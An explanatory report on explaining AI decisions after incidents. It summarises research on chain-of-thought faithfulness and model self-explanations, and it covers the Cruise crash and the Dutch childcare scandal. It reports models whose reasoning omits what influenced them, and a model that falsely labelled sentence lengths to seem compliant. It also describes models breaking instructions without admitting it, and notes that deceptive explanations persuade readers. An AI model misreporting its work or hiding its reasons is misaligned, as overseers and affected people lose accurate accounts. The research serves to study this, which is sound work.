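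When the researchers asked only for a change that would work, the models nearly always gave one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was asked to alter houses so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the data, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That is like telling someone refused a loan that she would have got it if she were a millionaire. Across all the models and tasks, only about 3% of answers were the smallest change that would have worked.

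When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the share of suggested changes that flipped the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Someone who received one of these explanations would probably have been told something false about her own case.

An operator can avoid this by testing the suggestion before sending it. It should give the model the altered case in a new conversation, because the original answer might influence a test run in the old one. If the decision changes, the operator can report that it changed in the test. The operator should also try smaller changes, or it may give the customer a much higher target than she needed to reach.

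### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even the chain of thought a model writes before it acts may not be faithful to how it reaches its decision. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picking out the cases where the hint changes the answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) counted keywords in the output of open-weight reasoning models and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An operator that keeps only the final answers may therefore lose most of the admissions.

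An agent gets much of its information from tools rather than from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's preferences. Each clue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

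Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. On all 15 models, it did so less often when the clue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

To see how much influence can go unrecorded, suppose that 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference, and the reasoning admits this in 20 of the 50, or 40%. Gema and colleagues' measure of unrecorded influence is then:

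0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3

So 30 of the 100 answers follow the preference with no sign in the reasoning that the model decided to do so. This measure doesn't prove that the clue caused each answer, but the researchers included only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue.

The car rental firm's agent had read the outdated record through a tool, and these models mentioned an influence least often when it came from a tool. If the agent's reasoning had never mentioned the closed account, the firm would have been wrong to rule out the record as a cause.

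*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without artificially planted hints. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning didn't mention, and some used clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of tests that only search for certain words, because a summary can leave something out and still be accurate. But after an incident, the omitted fact may be the one the affected person needs. There may also be less reasoning to read in future, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems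 without visible reasoning.

### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

A self-explanation could be useful even if it leaves a lot out. If a model writes that it judged a patient to be at risk because of his age, a reader should be able to predict what it would decide about a younger patient with the same symptoms. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from fields such as health, business and ethics. Other language models predicted each model's decision on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

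They measured the gain as:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 75% of the time without explanations and 82.5% of the time with them, the gain is 30% (0.075 ÷ 0.25), which is the share of errors the explanations removed. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. According to Mayne and colleagues, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tested people as well as language models, also had positive results.

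These gains are a good reason not to dismiss self-explanations altogether. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, though its explanation had given readers no reason to think that sex affected the decision.

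Most of the gain also came from having a sensible explanation, whatever its source. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families they tested, the unrelated model's explanation produced about 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own. The researchers see the remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Any such advantage is small, and an investigator could get most of the benefit by asking another model to suggest explanations.

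Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and investigated it by editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model misread a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", which made it look as if it returned numbers within that range. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

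The researchers then used such findings to train models to explain their own behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Other models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change what they did. They improved greatly, but only to about the level of a strong outside model reading the same conversation. In a test on two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour just as accurately as its own, so there was no sign that either had special knowledge of itself. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions.

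The two studies' results probably differ partly because the researchers chose different kinds of cases. Mayne and colleagues used routine yes-or-no judgements, where an obvious explanation is often right. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour. Incidents are usually surprising too, so the Karvonen results are a better guide to what an operator should expect when asking an agent why it deleted something.

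### Training models to admit faults

Developers can try to make self-explanations more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a separate report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the main answer's score.

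In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's letter didn't follow this pattern, but the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it did. In its report, the model wrote that it hadn't complied.

On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of responses. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all responses, including those that followed instructions. The model therefore failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all responses, or 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

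OpenAI found that when the model failed to admit a mistake, it was mostly because it was confused or hadn't realised it had made one. This seriously limits the method's use after an incident, because an agent that wrongly believes a deletion affects only a test version can't admit the mistake until somebody points it out. OpenAI also describes the method as a proof of concept, and it mainly shows whether a model broke its instructions, not why.

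Crane's "confession", by contrast, was an ordinary reply to an upset customer who had already made it clear that something terrible had happened.

### Treating the account as a lead

An agent's self-explanation can still save an investigator time by pointing to a file or command that nobody has looked at yet. The operator should treat it as a lead that may be worth following up but proves nothing by itself.

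1. Save the reply with the exact question, the model version and the conversation that the model could see. If possible, ask in a copy of the original session, before anyone has told the agent what went wrong, and with its tools switched off so that it can't do further damage.
2. Sort the statements into facts, motives and apology, and set the apology aside.
3. Check the facts against the records, starting with any that affect what people should do next. The Stack found that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reversed database changes. The same passage referred to the "development environment", so it might not have settled whether a live database was covered, but it was a good reason to contact Replit or try the rollback.
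4. Ask again in neutral and opposite wordings, starting from a fresh copy of the session each time. Repeat each wording, because *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model's explanation can vary even when its input is identical.
5. Turn any claim about motive that survives into a replay with the supposed cause removed.

Suppose the car rental firm's agent first wrote, "I rushed and assumed the account was inactive." The firm could then ask, "What did you read and do before the booking disappeared?" It could also ask the agent to explain why deleting the booking was right, and ask a separate copy of the agent to explain why it was wrong. Finally, it could ask a question with a false premise, such as "Why did you email the customer?" when the logs contain no such email. If the agent invents a reason for the email, the firm should put less trust in the other reasons it gave.

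Imagine that the firm asks each of the three questions about the booking 20 times. The closed account comes up in 17 of the neutral answers, 18 of those defending the deletion and 16 of those criticising it. "I rushed" comes up in 12 of the critical answers and in none of the others. Rushing seems to be a response to the question, so the firm should drop that explanation. The closed account is worth investigating, but the consistent answers don't prove that it mattered, because any model can read the record in the conversation and it is the obvious thing to blame. The firm got that proof from the replays.

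The firm should never send the agent's account to the customer as its own finding, even if the account turns out to be right. She should get the facts the firm has checked, from a person who can answer for them. If she has already seen the agent's text, perhaps because somebody posted it online, the firm should tell her which parts the records confirm and which are false or untested.

She may also ask the firm's own chatbot why her booking disappeared, as X's users asked Grok about its suspension. Sarkar suggests that a system should reply to such questions with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour. A disclaimer is better than an invented reason, but it doesn't answer her question. The chatbot should give her the explanation the firm has approved or, if there isn't one yet, put her in touch with the person handling her case.

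## Writing the explanation and checking that it is understood

The benefits agency now knows that it stopped the claimant's payment because of a missed appointment and a false address that a clerk had copied onto her record, and it has to tell her. Experiments suggest that if the agency pasted the output of explanation software into a letter, most readers would learn little from it, and some would come away believing things that aren't true.

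### What ordinary readers learn from explanations

Researchers who invent explanation methods rarely test them on people. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals included such a test. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw only the details of each house and the model's prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation: a score for how much each feature mattered, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values for each feature.

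Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. This is modest evidence for ranges, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. None of the explanations helped when participants later had to predict the model's output. The ranges did make people more willing to let the model decide for them, but that does not help a claimant decide whether to object.

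Counterfactuals have worked better with very simple systems. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Celar and Byrne with an algorithm that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Readers were more satisfied when told that three drinks would have kept the person under the limit than when told that five had put them over it. A rule with two marks on a record is closer to that algorithm than to a model of house prices, so a counterfactual may well suit the claimant's letter.

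Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI help. They propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output can't help a perfectly rational person who has already seen both, because it contains no new information.

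The claimant hasn't seen the inputs, though, so simply showing her the record would help her decide whether to object.

Counterfactuals can also mislead people about the world outside the system. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some of those participants also read counterfactuals about nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

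People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom get these things than people who had seen only the prediction, but they did not think the factors predicted salary any better. So the counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically. In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note that AI systems learn correlations, not causes. The recommendations fell back to the level of the group that had seen only the prediction.

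The agency should add a similar note. "Without the second address, your payment would have continued" is true of the agency's system, but a reader could easily conclude that having two addresses is itself a sign of dishonesty.

### Explanations that say nothing

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues studied "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested its effect on 189 Americans who were learning to choose the best age to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice question, one group read a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read a placebic one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group read no explanation.

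When tested without help, people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.9 years for those who had read none. The first group did significantly better than the second, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. People who did well in the test tended to say that the explanations had helped them, whichever kind they had read.

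Some studies have found that empty explanations increase people's trust in a system and their sense that it is fair. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real ones did. Shymanski and colleagues, who cite that study, did not find that empty explanations satisfied people more than no explanation.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 Germans to rate the fairness of decisions by public authorities about a daycare place, a university place and an asylum seeker's request to move. Some decision letters gave no reasons, and some added only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". For automated decisions, mentioning the regulations raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, while giving a specific reason, such as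 that the chosen daycare centres had no free places, raised it by about 1.2.

An honest, specific letter should also be better received. But an agency that judges its letters only by how readers feel about them could think it has improved a letter by adding a sentence with no information.

### Purposes and stories

People like explanations that give a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people watch short animations of traffic and explain what one car did. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. These raters preferred explanations written to say how the car's actions served its goal over ones written to say what would have had to change for the car to act differently. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the higher they rated it. People also attributed mental states to self-driving cars as readily as to cars with human drivers.

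The participants could not see the car's software, so their ratings show how good an explanation sounds, not whether it is faithful. A plain causal explanation could score nearly as well as one that gave the car a purpose. In one scenario, an explanation that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that it slowed because of two waiting pedestrians and a sharp turn scored 4.78. An operator that wants to give readers a purpose can honestly give its own, since someone at the agency had a purpose in adopting the fraud model.

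Language models are very good at turning figures into stories with a purpose. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to answer "Why does this make sense?", to complement methods that show how a system decided. In its example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of a patient's blood pressure drug. SHAP assigns 0.15 to her kidney tests, 0.12 to her age and −0.08 to her recent blood pressure readings. In the suggested narrative, the system recommends the lower dose because her readings have been consistently good and her kidneys need gentler treatment.

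This is much easier to read, but it no longer matches the figures. It leaves out her age, which had the second-largest figure. It gives her readings as the first reason for the lower dose, although a negative figure would normally mean that they counted against it. The remark about her kidneys may be a good medical argument for the recommendation, but it is a doctor's argument, and a patient would take it for an account of what the system did.

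Some evidence suggests that people feel better informed by such text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports earlier work in which adding a ChatGPT summary to a LIME or SHAP chart significantly improved comprehension. However, it treats comprehension largely as people's own view of how well they understand, which can be wrong. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, described by Shymanski and colleagues, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found what its title states and adds that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

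There is therefore better evidence that these narratives persuade readers than that they inform them. An agency could reasonably use a language model to shorten its sentences, but someone who knows the findings should then check every causal claim in the text.

### What harmed people want to hear

Hospitals have had to explain harmful mistakes for much longer than organizations that use AI have. In 2003, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues published a study of 13 American focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors. The patients wanted to hear about every error that harmed them, including what had happened, why, what the hospital would do about the consequences and how it would prevent a repeat. They also wanted an apology. The doctors agreed that they should disclose harmful errors, but said they would choose their words carefully, which often meant not saying that there had been an error.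 They worried that an apology might make them legally liable.

Charles Vincent and colleagues surveyed 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action. They considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they had received satisfactory. Besides an explanation and compensation, they wanted to protect other patients and hold the staff or the organisation accountable. People who sue have probably had worse explanations than most, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about patients in general. But the survey does suggest that a bad explanation can contribute to a decision to sue, which gives a legal department worried about lawsuits a reason to let the agency admit its mistake.

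Yurrita and co-researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted help making sense of algorithmic decisions, support in contesting them and a clear statement of who was responsible. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, also argues that people need to know why an organisation built and adopted a system before they can properly contest its decisions.

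### When the messenger has to guess

Many people first ask for an explanation from frontline staff, such as a counter clerk, a phone agent or a driver. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service that pools passengers in shared vehicles. An automated system decides whom to pick up, which route to take and whom to drop off first. Passengers who disliked its decisions asked the drivers to explain them, but the drivers had little training in the system's logic and little access to it.

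So the drivers made up explanations from what they could see and what they had learned on the job. One told passengers "the route changed because another passenger joined". Another said "this is set as the most efficient route overall". The first explanation gives a cause, which the driver could at least partly check on the screen. The second is a justification, and the driver could not know whether it was true of that trip.

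Drivers also watched passengers in the mirror for signs of annoyance and apologised for delays they hadn't caused. One admitted to speeding to make up lost time. Passengers rated drivers after each trip, so drivers had good reason to make their explanations convincing. The system's logs recorded none of this work. Sohn and colleagues warn that such explanations may differ from what the system did, and the operator may never find out.

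The system in that study was working as intended, but after an incident a guess can do more damage, because the person who hears it may rely on it in an appeal. If the claimant phones the agency before her letter arrives, whoever answers should have a short list of confirmed facts, the name of the person investigating and permission to say "I don't know yet". They should also be able to pass her questions on, since a question that staff hear often probably belongs in the letter.

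### A poor letter and a good one

Suppose the agency stopped a payment of €612 on 3 March and restored it on 24 March. (The dates, amounts and wording are invented.) A poor letter might read as follows:

| The poor letter | What the sentence gives |
|---|---|
| "We stopped your payment in accordance with the applicable regulations." | A justification in form only, since it names no regulation |
| "Our system considered your circumstances suspicious." | A reason, which nobody can show that the system had |
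| "If you had not missed your appointment, your payment would have continued." | A cause, which is true but hides the false address |
| "The system is highly accurate and protects public money." | A justification for using the system, not for stopping this payment |
| "We are sorry for any inconvenience." | An apology that admits nothing |
| "Your payments will now resume." | A remedy, with no date and no mention of the missing €612 |

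Most of these sentences are true or hard to disprove, but together they leave the claimant to blame herself.

The good letter is longer:

| The good letter | What the sentence or sentences give |
|---|---|
| "We were wrong to stop your payment of €612 on 3 March. You were entitled to the money, and I am sorry that you went without it for three weeks." | Admission |
| "In January, one of our staff copied another person's address onto your record by mistake." | Cause and admission |
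| "Our computer system gives every claim a score. A missed appointment or a second address does not stop a payment by itself, but the two together do." | Cause |
| "You had missed an appointment on 12 February, so the false address took your score over our limit. We removed the address and ran the system again, and your score was well under the limit." | Cause, with the test that supports it |
| "The score comes from patterns in past claims. It does not show that you did anything wrong." | A limit on what the cause means |
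| "We use the score because we do not have enough staff to check every claim." | Reason (the agency's own) |
| "We think it is fair to ask questions when a claim has both marks, because fraud takes money from people who need it." | Justification for checking |
| "It was not fair to stop your money before asking you about the address." | Admission |
| "We do not yet know why our checks missed the mistake, or whether it has affected other people. I will write to you about this by 30 April." | What is unknown |
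| "I am the head of payments, and I am responsible for putting this right." | Who is responsible |
| "On 24 March we corrected your record and paid you the €612. Staff must now confirm any new address with you before the system can use it." | Correction |
| "If the delay cost you anything, such as a late-rent charge, send me the bill and we will repay you." | Remedy |
| "The missed appointment is still on your record. If you had a good reason for missing it, or if you disagree with anything in this letter, call me or write to me by 30 June." | How to object |
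| "Someone who had no part in this decision will review your case. The advice centre named below can help you free of charge." | How to object |

The sentence about staffing belongs in the letter only if staffing was why the agency adopted the score, which someone should check in the minutes or the contract. The staffing justification covers only asking questions, and the next sentence keeps readers from thinking it also covers what the agency did.

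The letter contains no excuse, such as an overworked clerk, because that would be the agency's fault too. It also leaves out the individual scores, which the agency could put on a second page for her or her adviser. If the letter still seems too long, it would be better to cut the sentence on staffing than the one about the missed appointment, which she may still want to dispute.

### Testing the letter on readers

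The person who wrote the letter already knows what happened, so they can't easily judge whether the letter is clear. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and describes a common way of grouping what researchers measure. The groups are the quality of the explanation itself, people's satisfaction with it, their mental model of the system, and how well they perform a task. The agency should measure the last two, because the Social Security experiment shows that satisfaction can reveal very little.

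It could recruit 20 people who receive benefits and have never worked for the agency. Each reads the letter and a card with some facts about the claimant, including that she has only ever had one address and was in hospital on the day of her appointment. They then do three things:

1. They restate the letter in their own words, without looking at it. An answer counts as correct if it says that the agency put a false address on her record. "They stopped her money because she missed an appointment" is wrong.
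2. They predict two similar cases. One claimant has missed an appointment and has one address, so his payment continues. The other has missed an appointment and really does have two addresses, so hers stops. A reader who guessed would get both right a quarter of the time, which would be about 5 readers out of 20.
3. They find a ground on which the claimant could still object. The agency has already conceded the address, but the missed appointment is still on her record and she had a good reason for it.

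Suppose that 12 of the 20 find the ground. That is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for all claimants runs from about 36% to 81%. Nearly two-thirds of the letter's readers might therefore miss the ground, or fewer than a fifth, so the test is weak evidence of how well the letter works.

If 60 out of 100 readers found the ground, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Even if all 20 out of 20 readers found it, the lower limit would be 83%. These intervals are also valid only if the readers resemble the people who will get such letters, and volunteers for a reading test may well read better than average.

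A small test is more useful for comparing two drafts. Suppose 20 other people read the poor letter and only 4 find the ground. If the two letters were equally clear, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The agency would have good evidence that the longer letter is better, but only a rough idea of how good it is.

The eight people who failed deserve more attention than the percentage, because their mistakes can show which sentences to fix. If five of them thought the 30 June deadline applied only to late-rent charges, the agency can rewrite the sentence about the deadline the same afternoon and test the new version on different readers.

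### What makes a decision seem fair

The agency has to decide how much effort to put into the explanation, human review and a process for objecting. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) compared all three in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had refused. The versions differed in whether they explained the refusal, whether a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result, either by objecting and adding information or by asking a different person to decide again.

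Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. Both ratings were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness, so the study doesn't show that either measure is better than the other. It found no evidence that human oversight helped, and further analysis suggested that oversight may even make a process seem less consistent and more biased. Yurrita and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so oversight may still have a small benefit.

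In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, some letters carried an official's signature and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the human decision about 0.6 points fairer. Adding a specific reason to the automated decision raised its rating by about twice that much. When both letters gave specific reasons, people rated the human decision only about 0.2 points fairer.

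These results support spending on specific explanations and a real way to object before adding a human signature. But they only measure how fair the process seemed to participants, who were judging decisions about strangers and had not been told that the decision was mistaken. A human reviewer who phoned the claimant and asked about the second address would have prevented the incident, whether or not participants would have thought the procedure fairer.

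### Objecting and getting an answer

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, sets out six steps in an idealised challenge to an AI system's decision. Applied to the claimant, they would go like this:

1. She discovers the harm when her payment doesn't arrive.
2. She asks for an explanation.
3. She considers whether to challenge the decision, using the explanation and anything else she can find, such as an audit of the system.
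4. She argues that the agency should change the decision.
5. The agency may answer with a justification. Diakopoulos assigns this step to the AI system, but here the agency has to do it, because it chose the rule.
6. Someone settles the argument. The decision stands, or the agency changes the decision or the system.

Diakopoulos uses a refused loan to show two ways to contest a decision. The applicant can show that the bank has her debts wrong, or argue that a norm of fair lending should override the bank's policy on responsible lending. In the same way, the claimant could have said "that is not my address" or "nobody should lose money over a missed appointment". The poor letter never mentions an address, so it would have made the first argument almost impossible.

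Citing a 2026 study of dozens of cases by Pi and colleagues, Diakopoulos lists what operators do in practice to avoid challenges: they deny responsibility, play down the harm, blame their own staff, withhold information, close off channels for complaint, or delay. An agency can do several of these without meaning to if it has no one whose job is to reply.

People who challenge a decision together are harder to discourage because they can share the cost, the information and the work of understanding it, and can keep up the pressure for longer. They can also find wider problems. A false address on one claimant's record looks like a clerical error, but an advice centre that has seen nine letters with the same kind of mistake has found a fault in how the agency keeps its records, and can ask it to check everyone's.

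Whoever reviews an objection needs to know the reasons behind the decision and have the authority to act on them. The reply should address the ground the claimant gave. If she sends a hospital letter about 12 February, the agency should tell her whether it accepts the letter and whether it has removed the missed appointment from her record. If it refuses, it should say why and where she can appeal next. Explaining the false address again would be accurate but would not answer her question about the appointment.

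## Official explanations that failed after real incidents

Real organisations under pressure have given explanations much closer to the benefits agency's poor letter than to its good one. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, told reporters something untrue about a crash. The Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare payments without telling them what they had done wrong. Air Canada denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice, and xAI described a faulty software update without saying who had approved it.

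### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Much of the evidence about Cruise's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

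Early news stories blamed the taxi and left out the other driver, so Cruise began by correcting an error. It wrote on X that its car had "braked aggressively to minimise the impact" and that the other driver had fled (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Cruise robotaxi pins down US hit-and-run victim*). The staff who drafted Cruise's first statement did not yet know that the car had dragged the victim, but the claim about braking was misleading anyway. Exponent found that the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the hard braking came after the impact.

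Cruise also gave reporters a background note stating that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was an honest mistake when staff drafted the note at 12:16 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's incident channel that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct what Cruise had told the media. One person told the investigators that the leaders thought they would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Staff were still giving reporters the false sentence that afternoon, and removed it from their notes only on 13 October.

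Some people working for Cruise had known more, and sooner. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi. According to notes that a Cruise employee took later, a remote operator in Arizona had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Koopman criticises Cruise for having no reliable way to pass such information to the people writing its statements.

Before a video call on 3 October, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked in writing how the car had moved after the impact, and whether the car or a remote operator could have detected someone trapped underneath. Notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting show that a senior lawyer called this second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, and then wait for questions.

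The video kept freezing. The engineer paused it at the impact to take questions and never resumed it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but omitted the dragging from its written report that day and from a second report on 11 October.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the taxis, maintains that Cruise did not show it the second movement either. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting said they had shown the full video, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought the full video had probably played, perhaps with the end frozen, but considered this irrelevant because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging in words. Two employees recalled someone mentioning a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe, controlled stop. An official could have worked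 out from that phrase that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a woman was underneath it.

Cruise told the city's police, fire and transport officials everything the same day, which is evidence against a company-wide plan to hide the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. However, the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

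Cruise later admitted more than its lawyers had found. In 2024, it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case.

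### Why the taxi moved again

Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the woman was. After a collision, the car's software looked up the last tracked position of whatever it had hit. The woman had landed face down, and the laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over in the outermost lane.

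The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position and the car set off again. It stopped after 20 feet because it detected one wheel turning abnormally. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that the car's failure to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian had not contributed to its second movement, though many people would assume it had. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles as a possible person. Improving only the car's ability to recognise pedestrians might therefore have left the fault in place.

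Cruise published its own account of the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its permits. It wrote that the car had "attempted to pull over to avoid causing further road safety issues". This accurately described the engineers' purpose for the manoeuvre. But that purpose was no reason to move the car that night, because the car was already in the right lane and a woman was underneath it.

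The sentence left out both errors that set the car moving and made the movement sound justified. The term "minimal risk condition" has the same effect. Koopman points out that it means only a stable stop, not that the risk is as low as possible. Exponent's comparison with a human driver is more useful. Exponent concluded that an attentive person would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

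In January 2024 Cruise published a much better account, which explained the mistaken side impact and the map error and accepted Quinn Emanuel's criticisms. But Cruise also wrote that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had written only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman reads Exponent's data as showing that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

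A rough calculation shows why they could disagree. The woman entered the lane about 21.5 feet ahead of the taxi, which was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour, or 27 feet per second. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the taxi would need about 16 feet to stop. That leaves just over 5 feet, or a fifth of a second, for the software to react and the brakes to take hold. With so small a margin, Cruise was not justified in using the word "unavoidably". Koopman also notes that the taxi had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was still crossing its lane, well before the other car hit her.

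### What Dutch parents were told

Many Dutch parents waited years for an explanation. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice years childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reported that parents lost the allowance without being told why.

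*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes what happened to 232 parents who used the same childminding agency. In 2014 the tax authority stopped their allowance because it suspected they weren't entitled to it, and asked them for evidence. It then confirmed almost every decision and demanded repayment of the allowance for 2012 to 2014. It didn't tell the parents which documents were missing or inaccurate, so they found it very hard to explain in an objection why the authority was wrong.

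In 2017, after a parent had won an appeal at the Council of State, the parents' lawyer met with the authority to discuss why it had stopped the payments. Instead of explaining, the officials asked for more paperwork from the parents. The lawyer told the inquiry that the letter she then received was "just another request for information".

The authority also used a computer model to select applications for manual checks. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use discriminatory because one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, the civil servants who reviewed flagged parents received no information about why a score was high.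 They therefore couldn't tell a parent what had raised it. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that parents the authority had identified as fraudsters went years without answers about what they had done wrong.

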